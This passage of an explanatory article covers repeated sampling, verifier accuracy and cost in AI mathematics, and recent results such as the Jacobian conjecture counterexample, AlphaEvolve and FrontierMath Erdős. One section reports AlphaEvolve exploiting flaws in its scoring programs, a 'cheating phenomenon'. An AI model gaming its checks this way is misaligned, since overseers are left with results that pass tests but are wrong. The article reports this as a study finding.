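| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With repeated attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American olympiad qualifier. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Answers in that competition are whole numbers below 1,000, so repeated attempts will produce some lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. They found at least one sound argument for five of six problems that the base model solved, and for four of six that the trained model solved. The check was small, but it suggests that guessing doesn't fully explain the results.

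Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the curve at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning only makes better use of those the base model already has.

A fall in the total number of problems solved can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training typically makes eight attempts per problem. If even one succeeds, the chance of success on each attempt is probably about 1/8, so pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it still makes the model rely more on a few approaches, which can leave it unable to solve other problems.

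They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60 per cent of the time. In their second experiment, which provides stronger evidence, they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so training could only make the wrong approaches less likely and leave more probability for others. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of the method raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on a 2025 olympiad qualifier, a gain of only three problems out of 30.

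Other replies used artificial tasks that the base model never solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model failed to solve any of a family of synthetic puzzles in 128 attempts each, but solved all of the test puzzles after reinforcement learning in stages. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that works with images never solved mazes with two or more turns in up to 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10 per cent of the two-turn mazes. These results are hard to explain as better selection among solutions the model already produced, but such puzzles are much narrower than mathematics.

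Part of the dispute is over how many attempts to allow before saying that a model "could not have solved" a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so the phrase always assumes some limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how making each step more reliable can let a model solve problems that were out of reach. If a proof needs 30 steps and the model gets each right 70 per cent of the time, it completes about one proof in 44,000. At 95 per cent per step, it completes about one in five. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before.

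*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training can widen it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. This fits the experiments above, though none of them used a model close in size to today's strongest. In practice, someone who can make only one attempt should choose the heavily trained model, but someone who can make hundreds and has a reliable checker may do better with a less trained one.

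### Choosing an answer

Even when one of the attempts is correct, a user has to find it among the others. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being correct (p = 0.01), and a checker passes every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 will be right and all of them will pass, while about 9,900 will be wrong and about 495 of those will pass. Only about 17 per cent of the accepted answers are then correct, and the percentage would be the same with a million attempts.

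In general, if the checker passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the correct share of accepted answers is

t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p)).

Iyengar derives the chance of getting a correct answer by picking at random from those the checker accepts after k attempts. It equals the share of accepted answers that are correct, multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer. In the example, it is 1 per cent after one attempt, 8 per cent after ten and almost 17 per cent after 100, where it levels off. With a perfect checker, it would be 63 per cent after 100 attempts and would keep rising.

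Harder problems need stricter checkers. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of being correct, the checker can pass at most about one in 1,900 wrong answers for 95 per cent of accepted answers to be correct. If p = 0.0001, the limit is about one in 190,000.

Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, is the simplest method and one of the weakest on hard problems. If the right answer appears in 1 per cent of attempts and a particular wrong answer in 5 per cent, more attempts make voting more likely to pick the wrong one. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH rose by more than 15 points between 100 and 10,000 attempts. Over the same range, the success rate with voting or with a model trained to score answers rose at best from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Voting also requires answers that can be counted, such as numbers, so it is of little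 use for proofs.

Another language model can act as the judge. Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes, but Iyengar found that they often make the same ones. A third of 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements rather than one slightly increased the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judgements did help, adding 4.8 percentage points to the success rate with 64 attempts to choose from.

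Those judges assessed answers from a model released in 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with the olympiad medallists suggests that newer judges can be much better, at least on problems with known solutions. Answers to open problems are harder to judge. In the Gemini sweep of the Erdős problems, most of the answers that Aletheia's own checker accepted were fundamentally flawed.

The usual checker for computer code is a set of tests, but a program can pass them all and still contain an error that none of them triggers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests from two sets of simple programming tasks as the checker. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. For the weaker models, so many accepted programs were wrong that no number of attempts could match one attempt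 by GPT-4o, then among the strongest models.

They also considered what happens when a wrong answer does harm, such as a bug in software that people use. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A problem that still has no accepted answer after many attempts is probably hard, so whatever finally passes is more likely to be wrong. If a mistake does more harm than a correct answer does good, it may be best not to use a weak model at all.

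Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5 per cent of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o. If 10 per cent of Vicuna's programs and 90 per cent of GPT-4o's were correct, about 12 per cent of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's accepted programs would be more reliable only because it wrote so few wrong ones. It would lose that advantage on a problem that it almost never solves, and its plausible errors would then matter much more. Developers therefore have to measure a checker's accuracy again whenever they change the model.

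A checker can also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the dataset listed as correct. This error is less harmful because the model can usually make more attempts until a right answer passes.

Formal proof avoids the ceiling. Lean accepts only valid proofs of the statement it receives, so f is effectively zero and every increase in coverage is an increase in correct results. The remaining danger is a proof that exploits a misstated conjecture. Requiring Lean also lowers p, because the model may have a sound argument but fail to write out every step in a form Lean accepts. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how much p falls and how much work it would take people to check proofs written in prose.

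### What a correct answer costs

Let c be the cost of one attempt, including any automatic check, and r the cost of having an expert read an accepted answer. If the checker accepts a share s of all attempts, each attempt costs c + s·r on average. It produces a correct, accepted answer with probability t·p, so

cost per correct answer = (c + s·r) / (t·p).

Suppose an attempt costs $10, p = 0.01 and an expert charges $3,000 to read an answer. With the checker that passes 5 per cent of wrong answers, each correct answer costs $1,000 in attempts and $17,850 in reading fees. With a checker that passes one wrong answer in 1,000, the fees fall to about $3,300. In this example, halving the price of an attempt would save $500, while the better checker would save more than $14,000.

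The formula gives the cost for a problem with a known p. On a list of problems, each further solution costs more as the easy problems run out. The next table uses the mixed set of 100 problems again. Each attempt costs $10, the automatic checker is perfect, and the model makes no further attempts at a problem once it has solved it.

| Attempts at each unsolved problem | Problems newly solved | Cost per newly solved problem |
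|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 22 | about $380 |
| 11th to 100th | 17 | about $3,700 |
| 101st to 1,000th | 11 | about $42,000 |

In the last row, about 98 per cent of the money goes on the 50 problems that the model can never solve.

Published costs per attempt are scarce. In 2024, Brown and colleagues gave three models the same 300 software faults to fix. Five attempts per fault with a DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of them for $10.80 in total, about 12 cents per solution. One attempt per fault solved 24 per cent with GPT-4o, at about 54 cents per solution, and 26.7 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 64 cents. The weaker DeepSeek model could solve more faults for less money because tests checked every attempt at almost no cost.

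An expert's cost per correct answer is the cost of the hours spent divided by the chance of success. Epoch AI estimates that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, which gives a rough basis for comparison. An expert who charges $100 an hour and is sure to solve such a problem in 80 hours costs $8,000. A model with a perfect checker is cheaper at $10 per attempt if p, its chance of success on each attempt, is above one in 800, and at $300 per attempt if p is above one in 27. If the expert has only an even chance of success, the expert's cost per correct answer doubles, and the model needs only half the success rate to be cheaper.

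The roughly $10,000 per solution in FrontierMath Erdős isn't comparable to the expert's $8,000 in this example, because the expert was certain to succeed, whereas specialists had already failed on Bloom's conjectures. Mathematicians also seldom record the hours they spend on problems they don't solve.

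## Searching for counterexamples and constructions

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that two, three or four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched by computer in 1966 and found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides of 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ equal 61,917,364,224. Finding the four numbers on the left takes much more work, since there are about 18 million ways to choose four positive whole numbers below 144. The gap between finding and checking is how much more work it takes to find an object with the required properties than to confirm that a given object has them.

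A system that can make many quick attempts is well suited to problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A single counterexample settles a question no matter how many attempts failed before it, and each failure takes up only the time needed to make the attempt and quickly check it. A wrong proof can take far longer to rule out, because the error may be anywhere in it and a referee may need weeks to find it. The same reasoning applies to constructions, where the aim is to build an object that beats a record, such as a denser packing of spheres. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark from problems that are hard to solve but whose answers a program can check.

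Some counterexamples are hard to check. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes how a machine answered a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry from Alexander Grothendieck. The counterexample took about a thousand lines, while the Lean proof that the unit distance conjecture is false took more than a million. That conjecture concerns arbitrarily large sets of points, so measuring the distances in one picture could not refute it.

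### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture has a counterexample short enough to fit in a social media post. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) slides each point sideways by the square of its height, and another polynomial map, (x, y) → (x − y², y), undoes it.

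A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map magnifies a tiny region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map doesn't flatten or fold the space there, so it has an inverse near that point. The Jacobian conjecture claims that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses it everywhere. If the conjecture were true, local invertibility would imply global invertibility for these maps, as Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

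A counterexample needs a constant non-zero determinant and two points that the map sends to the same place. Either condition is easy to meet alone. The sliding map has determinant 1 everywhere but never merges points. The map (x, y) → (x², y) merges (1, 0) with (−1, 0), but its determinant is 2x, which varies. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version of the conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any dimension in 1939. Well-known mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, published proofs that contained subtle errors.

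On 19 July 2026, shortly after the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5, which worked on the problem during the match. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

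*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives three points that map to (−1/4, 0, 0): (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so f₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and a similarly short calculation gives zero for the other two coordinates. The Jacobian determinant takes longer to calculate by hand, but a computer algebra program can expand it in moments, and every term cancels except −2.

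Some algebra shows how the map merges points without folding space anywhere. Suppose it sends a point with x ≠ 0 to (a, b, c). Then s = y + 1/x is a root of the equation

cs³ − 2s² + bs − 2a = 0,

and 1/x is half the derivative of the left-hand side at that root. A typical cubic has three different roots among the complex numbers, so three different points typically land on the same target. In most maps, two such points can meet as the target moves, and the determinant is zero where they do. Here two roots can merge only where the derivative is zero, which would make 1/x zero. As the roots approach each other, the two points therefore move off to infinity instead of meeting.

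Checking a candidate takes little computation, but blind guessing would have been hopeless. Alpöge's map consists of three polynomials in three variables, of degrees seven, six and four. Polynomials of those degrees have 239 coefficients in total, and only 16 are non-zero in his map. Even someone who knew the degrees and that every coefficient was a whole number from −3 to 12 would have about 10²⁸⁸ candidates to test. The search must have used some structure to rule out nearly all of them.

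Other people confirmed and extended the result within days. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a formal proof in Isabelle, another proof assistant, covering the determinant, the three points and the absence of a polynomial inverse. The proof also covers every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) records that Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and that Speyer explained the mechanism geometrically on 23 July. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

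Much less is public about the search. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for suggesting the problem. A footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) adds that the prompt included encouragement similar to "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The footnote doesn't give the number of failed attempts or how much mathematical guidance Alpöge provided. The result disproves the conjecture, but without these details it is hard to estimate how often such a search would succeed.

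Two months later, van den Essen (2026) described a simpler method in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. He had written a book on polynomial maps in 2000, so a specialist could probably have done the necessary mathematics. But he found this method after seeing the counterexample, and knowing that one exists helps considerably.

### Evolving a program

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system from the 2025 test on 67 problems, automates guess-and-check for problems where some wrong answers are better than others. A person supplies a few simple programs and a scoring program. AlphaEvolve runs each simple program and scores the object it produces. It then gives some of the better programs to a language model, which writes altered versions. AlphaEvolve scores these the same way and starts the next round with the best of them.

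Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, illustrate the idea with a network of 50 points. The task is to draw as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four links. An ordinary search would start with a random network and add or remove links one at a time, keeping changes that help, until no small change improves it, which may leave it far from the best answer. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, instead changes a short program that draws the network. The best network is highly symmetrical and can be described in a few lines of code, while many of the mediocre networks that trap an ordinary search cannot.

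However, a computer can test millions of networks in the time it takes to call a language model once. AlphaEvolve therefore usually evolves programs that search for an object instead of programs that construct one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one call to the model can lead to millions of quick trials. Early programs tend to make large changes to the object, while later ones make fine adjustments.

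Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. Some of the problems were already solved, so the system could at best match those results. Preparing it for each problem reportedly took only a few hours. On one inequality, many runs with a cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars, but the same model couldn't produce the more elaborate constructions on a harder problem.

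That harder problem concerned Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points, where q is the number of values each coordinate can have. For every point of the plane, a Nikodym set contains all of some line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. The aim is to leave as many points as possible out of the set. When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^1.5 points. AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q. For q = 10,201, these come to roughly a million and 94,000, ignoring constant factors. After the researchers told it that the larger number was possible, without explaining how to reach it, AlphaEvolve eventually found several constructions that leave out about q^1.5 points.

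Expert advice in the prompt almost always improved the results too, and AlphaEvolve did much better when a specialist in the problem was using it. The most useful hint in the Nikodym experiment was what size is possible, which nobody knows for an open problem. Researchers could still run the search with several invented targets, and a false one would waste only computing time, because the scoring program would give no credit for missing it.

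AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the scoring programs, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a problem requires a function that is never negative, the scoring program might check only a thousand points, and the search may find a function that is positive at all of them but negative somewhere in between. In other runs, the system exploited unreliable answers from a cheap language model in the set-up. A person would probably notice such a mistake, but a search that keeps whatever scores best will build on it, so a small flaw can misdirect the whole run.

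The scoring program also has to reward partial success. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than the number that touch, which gives a near miss no more credit than a wild guess. The Jacobian conjecture has no obvious score of this kind, because a map whose determinant is nearly constant may be far from a counterexample.

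A construction that scores perfectly in tests still needs a proof when the question covers infinitely many cases. AlphaEvolve found small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, by testing its constructions on many large primes. In three dimensions, Gemini Deep Think proved that one construction works for every suitable prime, and AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

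### Gowers on what models are good at

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Willison (2026), a software developer, the company said each cost under $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. On 12 August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the ten results "extraordinarily impressive" and observed that almost all of the most famous problems that models have solved, including the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures, were settled by a counterexample.

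Gowers says models also prove difficult statements, though their best theorems have mostly not matched their best counterexamples. He doubts that the logical form of a statement explains the difference. For example, according to Vinogradov's theorem, there is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes. Formally, proving it means finding a suitable N, but nobody would call that number an example, because all the difficulty lies in proving the claim about primes.

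Gowers thinks an example counts as a counterexample only if people had good reason to believe the statement it refutes. One of OpenAI's ten results was a non-sofic group, which can't be approximated by finite groups in a particular way. Gowers thinks few experts strongly believed that every group was sofic, so he would call it the first example of a non-sofic group rather than a counterexample. OpenAI also showed that when the links between points are coloured with k colours, the number of points needed to force a triangle of one colour grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had once worked on this problem, looking for a construction that would show this.

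He suspects that the method of search matters more than the type of answer. Models know a lot of mathematics and can get through many failed attempts quickly, so they should do well where the best approach is to try many ordinary ideas until one works. He lists eight ways to look for an example and guesses how well most of them suit a model.

| Method | Gowers's guess |
|---|---|
| Try the standard examples in turn | Suits models |
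| Combine standard examples in standard ways | No explicit guess |
| Leave the object undefined and add conditions as the argument requires them | People may have an advantage |
| Try to prove the opposite and study the obstacle | People may have an advantage |
| Make a guess, diagnose its fault and correct it | People may have an advantage |
| Build the object in stages, meeting one condition at each | Suits models |
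| Choose at random and show that the choice can work | Suits models, unless it needs significant new ideas |
| Show that almost every object works | Suits models |

The methods that may favour people require judging whether an approach is making progress, an ability Gowers calls a "nose". This judgement matters most when the possible lines of argument branch so often that even a computer can't explore them all. AlphaEvolve fits this account well because it corrects one guess after another but uses a numerical score, rather than its own judgement, to identify which guesses are improving.

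His evidence that models lack this judgement comes partly from his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro. The model often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. These reports sounded promising at first, but less so after five of them had led to no visible progress. Published proofs seldom record their authors' dead ends, so a model has few examples from which to learn when to give up. A system that can explore many dead ends also has less need to learn to avoid them.

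Gowers admits that he has no scientific test of these claims. He suggests testing which kinds of carefully designed problems weaker models can solve when shielded from much of the literature. He also relies on experts who said, after seeing a solution, that a small hint would have been enough for a specialist, and such judgments are prone to hindsight bias.

The pattern in the famous results may also have a simpler cause. A conjecture usually becomes famous because many people believe it and try to prove it, so fewer people look for counterexamples. A model that tries both to prove and to refute such conjectures would then succeed more often by finding counterexamples, even if it were equally good at both. The non-sofic group is a partial exception, since mathematicians had already proposed several ways to construct one.

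Gowers says he would be confident that models had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid with three values for each coordinate. No three of its points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges of the grid. The 2016 proof used a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and showed that for large n a cap set has fewer than 2.756ⁿ of the 3ⁿ points. FunSearch later built unusually large cap sets, which give lower bounds on the maximum size. It could score each set it built, but examples can't prove that no larger set exists.

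He expects models to keep improving quickly and thinks they will probably acquire this ability quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticizes other coverage for turning this careful position into a dismissal of models as poor creative thinkers.

### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints, at most one per paper, to avoid the reporting bias of famous results. Models attempted the conjectures in up to three passes. A model could return a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". Only unresolved conjectures went on to the next pass, together with the earlier attempts.

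| | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
| Conjectures tried | 200 | 118 | 92 |
| Counterexamples proposed | 49 | 15 | 6 |
| Proofs proposed | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Median cost per conjecture | $0.97 | $0.41 | $1.71 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs in total. A fresh copy of the model that produced each answer then reviewed it, and about 84 per cent of the answers passed. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a rate of solved problems, because no experts checked the mathematics and a model may miss the same error twice.

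If the median costs are typical, the 410 attempts cost about $400, or a little over $3 per proposed answer. Expert checking would cost far more, but counterexamples have an advantage over proofs here because a specialist could usually check a simple one quickly.

Counterexamples outnumbered proofs by about 1.3 to one, as Gowers's account would suggest, but most of them were very simple. Of the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived review, a model rated about 60 per cent as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. Many of the conjectures were only months old, and the people who posed them may never have tested them seriously, so the successes could be due as much to this lack of testing as to any skill at finding counterexamples. The third pass, which tried only the remaining conjectures,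 produced more proofs than counterexamples. The model rated five of the six counterexamples from that pass as non-trivial modifications of known objects.

Many of the simple counterexamples probably exploited a mistake in a conjecture's wording. One answer refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a graph with one vertex, labelled a "literal counterexample". Whoever posed those conjectures almost certainly meant to exclude such cases. The models were instructed to interpret each conjecture as intended, but a paper may state a necessary condition only in its introduction, or leave it out because every specialist assumes it.

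A search for counterexamples is especially prone to this problem, because a statement made false by a missing condition is often very easy to refute. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conjectures omit a condition, and a model uses the omission to refute 90 of them. Suppose another 50 are false even as intended, and the model refutes 15. Six in seven of its counterexamples would then refute only the misstated version of a conjecture. Most of the technically correct answers in the Gemini sweep of the Erdős problems likewise failed to address the intended question.

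Such answers still have some use, since an author would presumably like to know that a published conjecture is false as written. The models often listed amendments that would rule out their own counterexample. Someone could give the model the amended conjecture and repeat this until it finds an interesting counterexample or fails to find any.

The proofs had a different weakness, which was that some weren't original. Nine concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, although three of those nine included an independent argument. Others followed almost immediately from published results. Jenne and colleagues classified some of the rest as apparently original, but the team doesn't specialize in most of the fields.

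After three passes, 75 conjectures remained unresolved. The final attempts at these contained a median of eight lemmas, propositions or theorems with proofs, and Jenne and colleagues say the attempts seem to have almost reached a solution. Gowers had the same experience with GPT-5.6 Pro. The number of proved statements in an unresolved attempt didn't predict whether the next pass would succeed.

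## Why trial and error fails on hard problems

A model that has proved eight lemmas about a conjecture may be one step from a proof, or the lemmas may all be true but irrelevant. How far trial and error can go depends largely on whether a person or a program can tell which is the case.

Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing each one correctly. If the model can check only the finished proof, it has to guess all ten steps correctly at once, which takes ten billion tries on average. If it can check each step along the way, it can repeat that step until it is right, which takes ten tries on average, so the whole proof takes about 100 tries.

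A single check after the fifth step cuts the average from ten billion tries to 200,000, because each half takes 100,000. Imperfect checks also help. If a checker tests each step and passes every correct step but also one in 20 wrong steps, the model gets through all ten steps in about 69 guesses, and about one run in 41 contains no mistake. If a reliable check at the end rejects the flawed runs, the model should have a correct proof after about 2,800 guesses.

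All these figures assume that the right choice eventually comes up. If the model never produces an idea that one step requires, more attempts won't help, and checking each step only shows where it got stuck. If the idea comes up once in a million tries, even the search that checks every step takes about a million tries, nearly all of them at that one step.

This example needs a measure of progress. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it helps prove the theorem. AlphaEvolve's scoring programs do measure progress, but few proofs come with such a score.

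### Eleven attempts at one problem

Naskręcki, in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, examines eleven attempts by an unnamed language model at a problem he wrote for FrontierMath's Tier 4. The model could write and run programs, used more than 100,000 tokens per attempt, and started from scratch each time. The answer is a large whole number, and the official solution has seven steps, which he describes only in outline to keep the problem secret.

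One attempt gave the correct answer. The table shows how far the ten failed attempts got with each step.

| Step | Complete | Partial | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a simpler structure within the problem | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Calculate a key property of the objects | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive a set of auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 | 4 |
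| 5. Express the count in terms of the auxiliary objects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which cases meet the constraints | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Use a symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Combining the ten failed attempts would have gained little over the best one. That attempt, the ninth, had four complete steps and parts of steps 3 and 5. The other nine could have added only part of step 7, the one step it lacked entirely.

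The steps also weren't independent, as ten separate guesses would be. Of all eleven attempts, five completed step 1, seven completed step 2, and only one completed each of steps 3, 5 and 7. If each step had succeeded or failed independently at these rates, about one attempt in 93,000 would have completed all seven. In fact one in eleven did, because the same attempt completed steps 3, 5 and 7. Perhaps recognising the special class in step 3 made the later steps much easier, in which case most of the difficulty lay in a single idea.

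The model had no good way to tell whether its approach was working. It couldn't run its program on a case as large as the one in the question, and in the successful attempt it called its correct answer "our best guess". In three of the failed attempts, it extrapolated from small cases and gave answers 6.4 to 6.8 per cent too high. Those three attempts probably shared the same mistake, but someone who saw only them might have taken the closeness of their answers to each other as confirmation.

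Starting afresh was also wasteful. All eleven attempts spent the first 20 to 30 per cent of their tokens on the same opening moves.

Naskręcki produced this analysis with the help of Claude Code, and its details are approximate. Some of the figures are inconsistent. He gives the failed attempts an average of 2.2 points out of 7, with one point for a complete step and half a point for a partial one, but the marks in his table average 2.9. Eleven attempts are also too few to measure a success rate, since one success in eleven is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 41 per cent.

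### Sixty-eight open conjectures

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős from the 652 problems then open on his website. Epoch AI reports his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of similar importance and difficulty.

The conjectures cover 65 numbered problems. One of these, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. Bloom avoided problems whose solution would immediately settle another on the list. But seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairs all have different sums, so one missing idea could account for several failures.

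A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Fifty of the formal statements come from *Formal Conjectures*, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. A program called Comparator checks each submission on a separate system that the model can't alter. It rejects a submission that proves a slightly different statement, changes a definition to make the conjecture trivial, or assumes the conjecture as an axiom.

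Five models attempted each conjecture once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) settled none.

Astra proved the conjecture in problem 126, which concerns how many different primes must divide at least one of the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. For the set 1, 2, 3, 4, the sums are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the primes that divide them are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as a power of n.

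Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 74, which concerns colouring infinite networks of points so that linked points have different colours. In these networks, any n points need only two colours once you delete a few of the links between them, and the number of deletions allowed grows with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly this number grows, some such network would still need infinitely many colours. Astra showed that three colours are enough if it grows slowly enough.

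These two solutions cost $247 and $218. Including the 66 failures, the average was roughly $10,000 per solution, but that figure is based on only two successes. At 95 per cent confidence, the success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 per cent, so the cost per solution could range from $3,000 to more than $80,000.

OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the harness applied the $300 limit using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. The failed attempts had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of the conjecture in problem 1. They acknowledge that this correction is imperfect. When Astra had spent $300 at its true prices, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and it might have worked differently if the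 tool had shown the true balance.

### What more money bought

Epoch AI then reran the same version of Astra on most of the conjectures, usually with a larger budget and changes to the harness. These attempts weren't systematic, so they don't count towards the benchmark score. Across the original run and the reruns, Astra settled five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
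|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, while all four solutions to the other three problems cost more. A second benchmark run with the same model and limit would therefore probably settle the same two conjectures. Failure at one budget is weak evidence that the model would fail at a larger one. With a limit of $100, Astra would have solved problem 74 in two of six attempts and problem 126 in none of four.

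A model may also succeed more often on problems that can be solved in several ways, because each attempt is more likely to find one of them. In what they call a superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs for problem 74, and three among the four proofs for problem 126. Both disproofs for problem 1 used essentially the same argument. With only five solved problems, this is only a plausible explanation.

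Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

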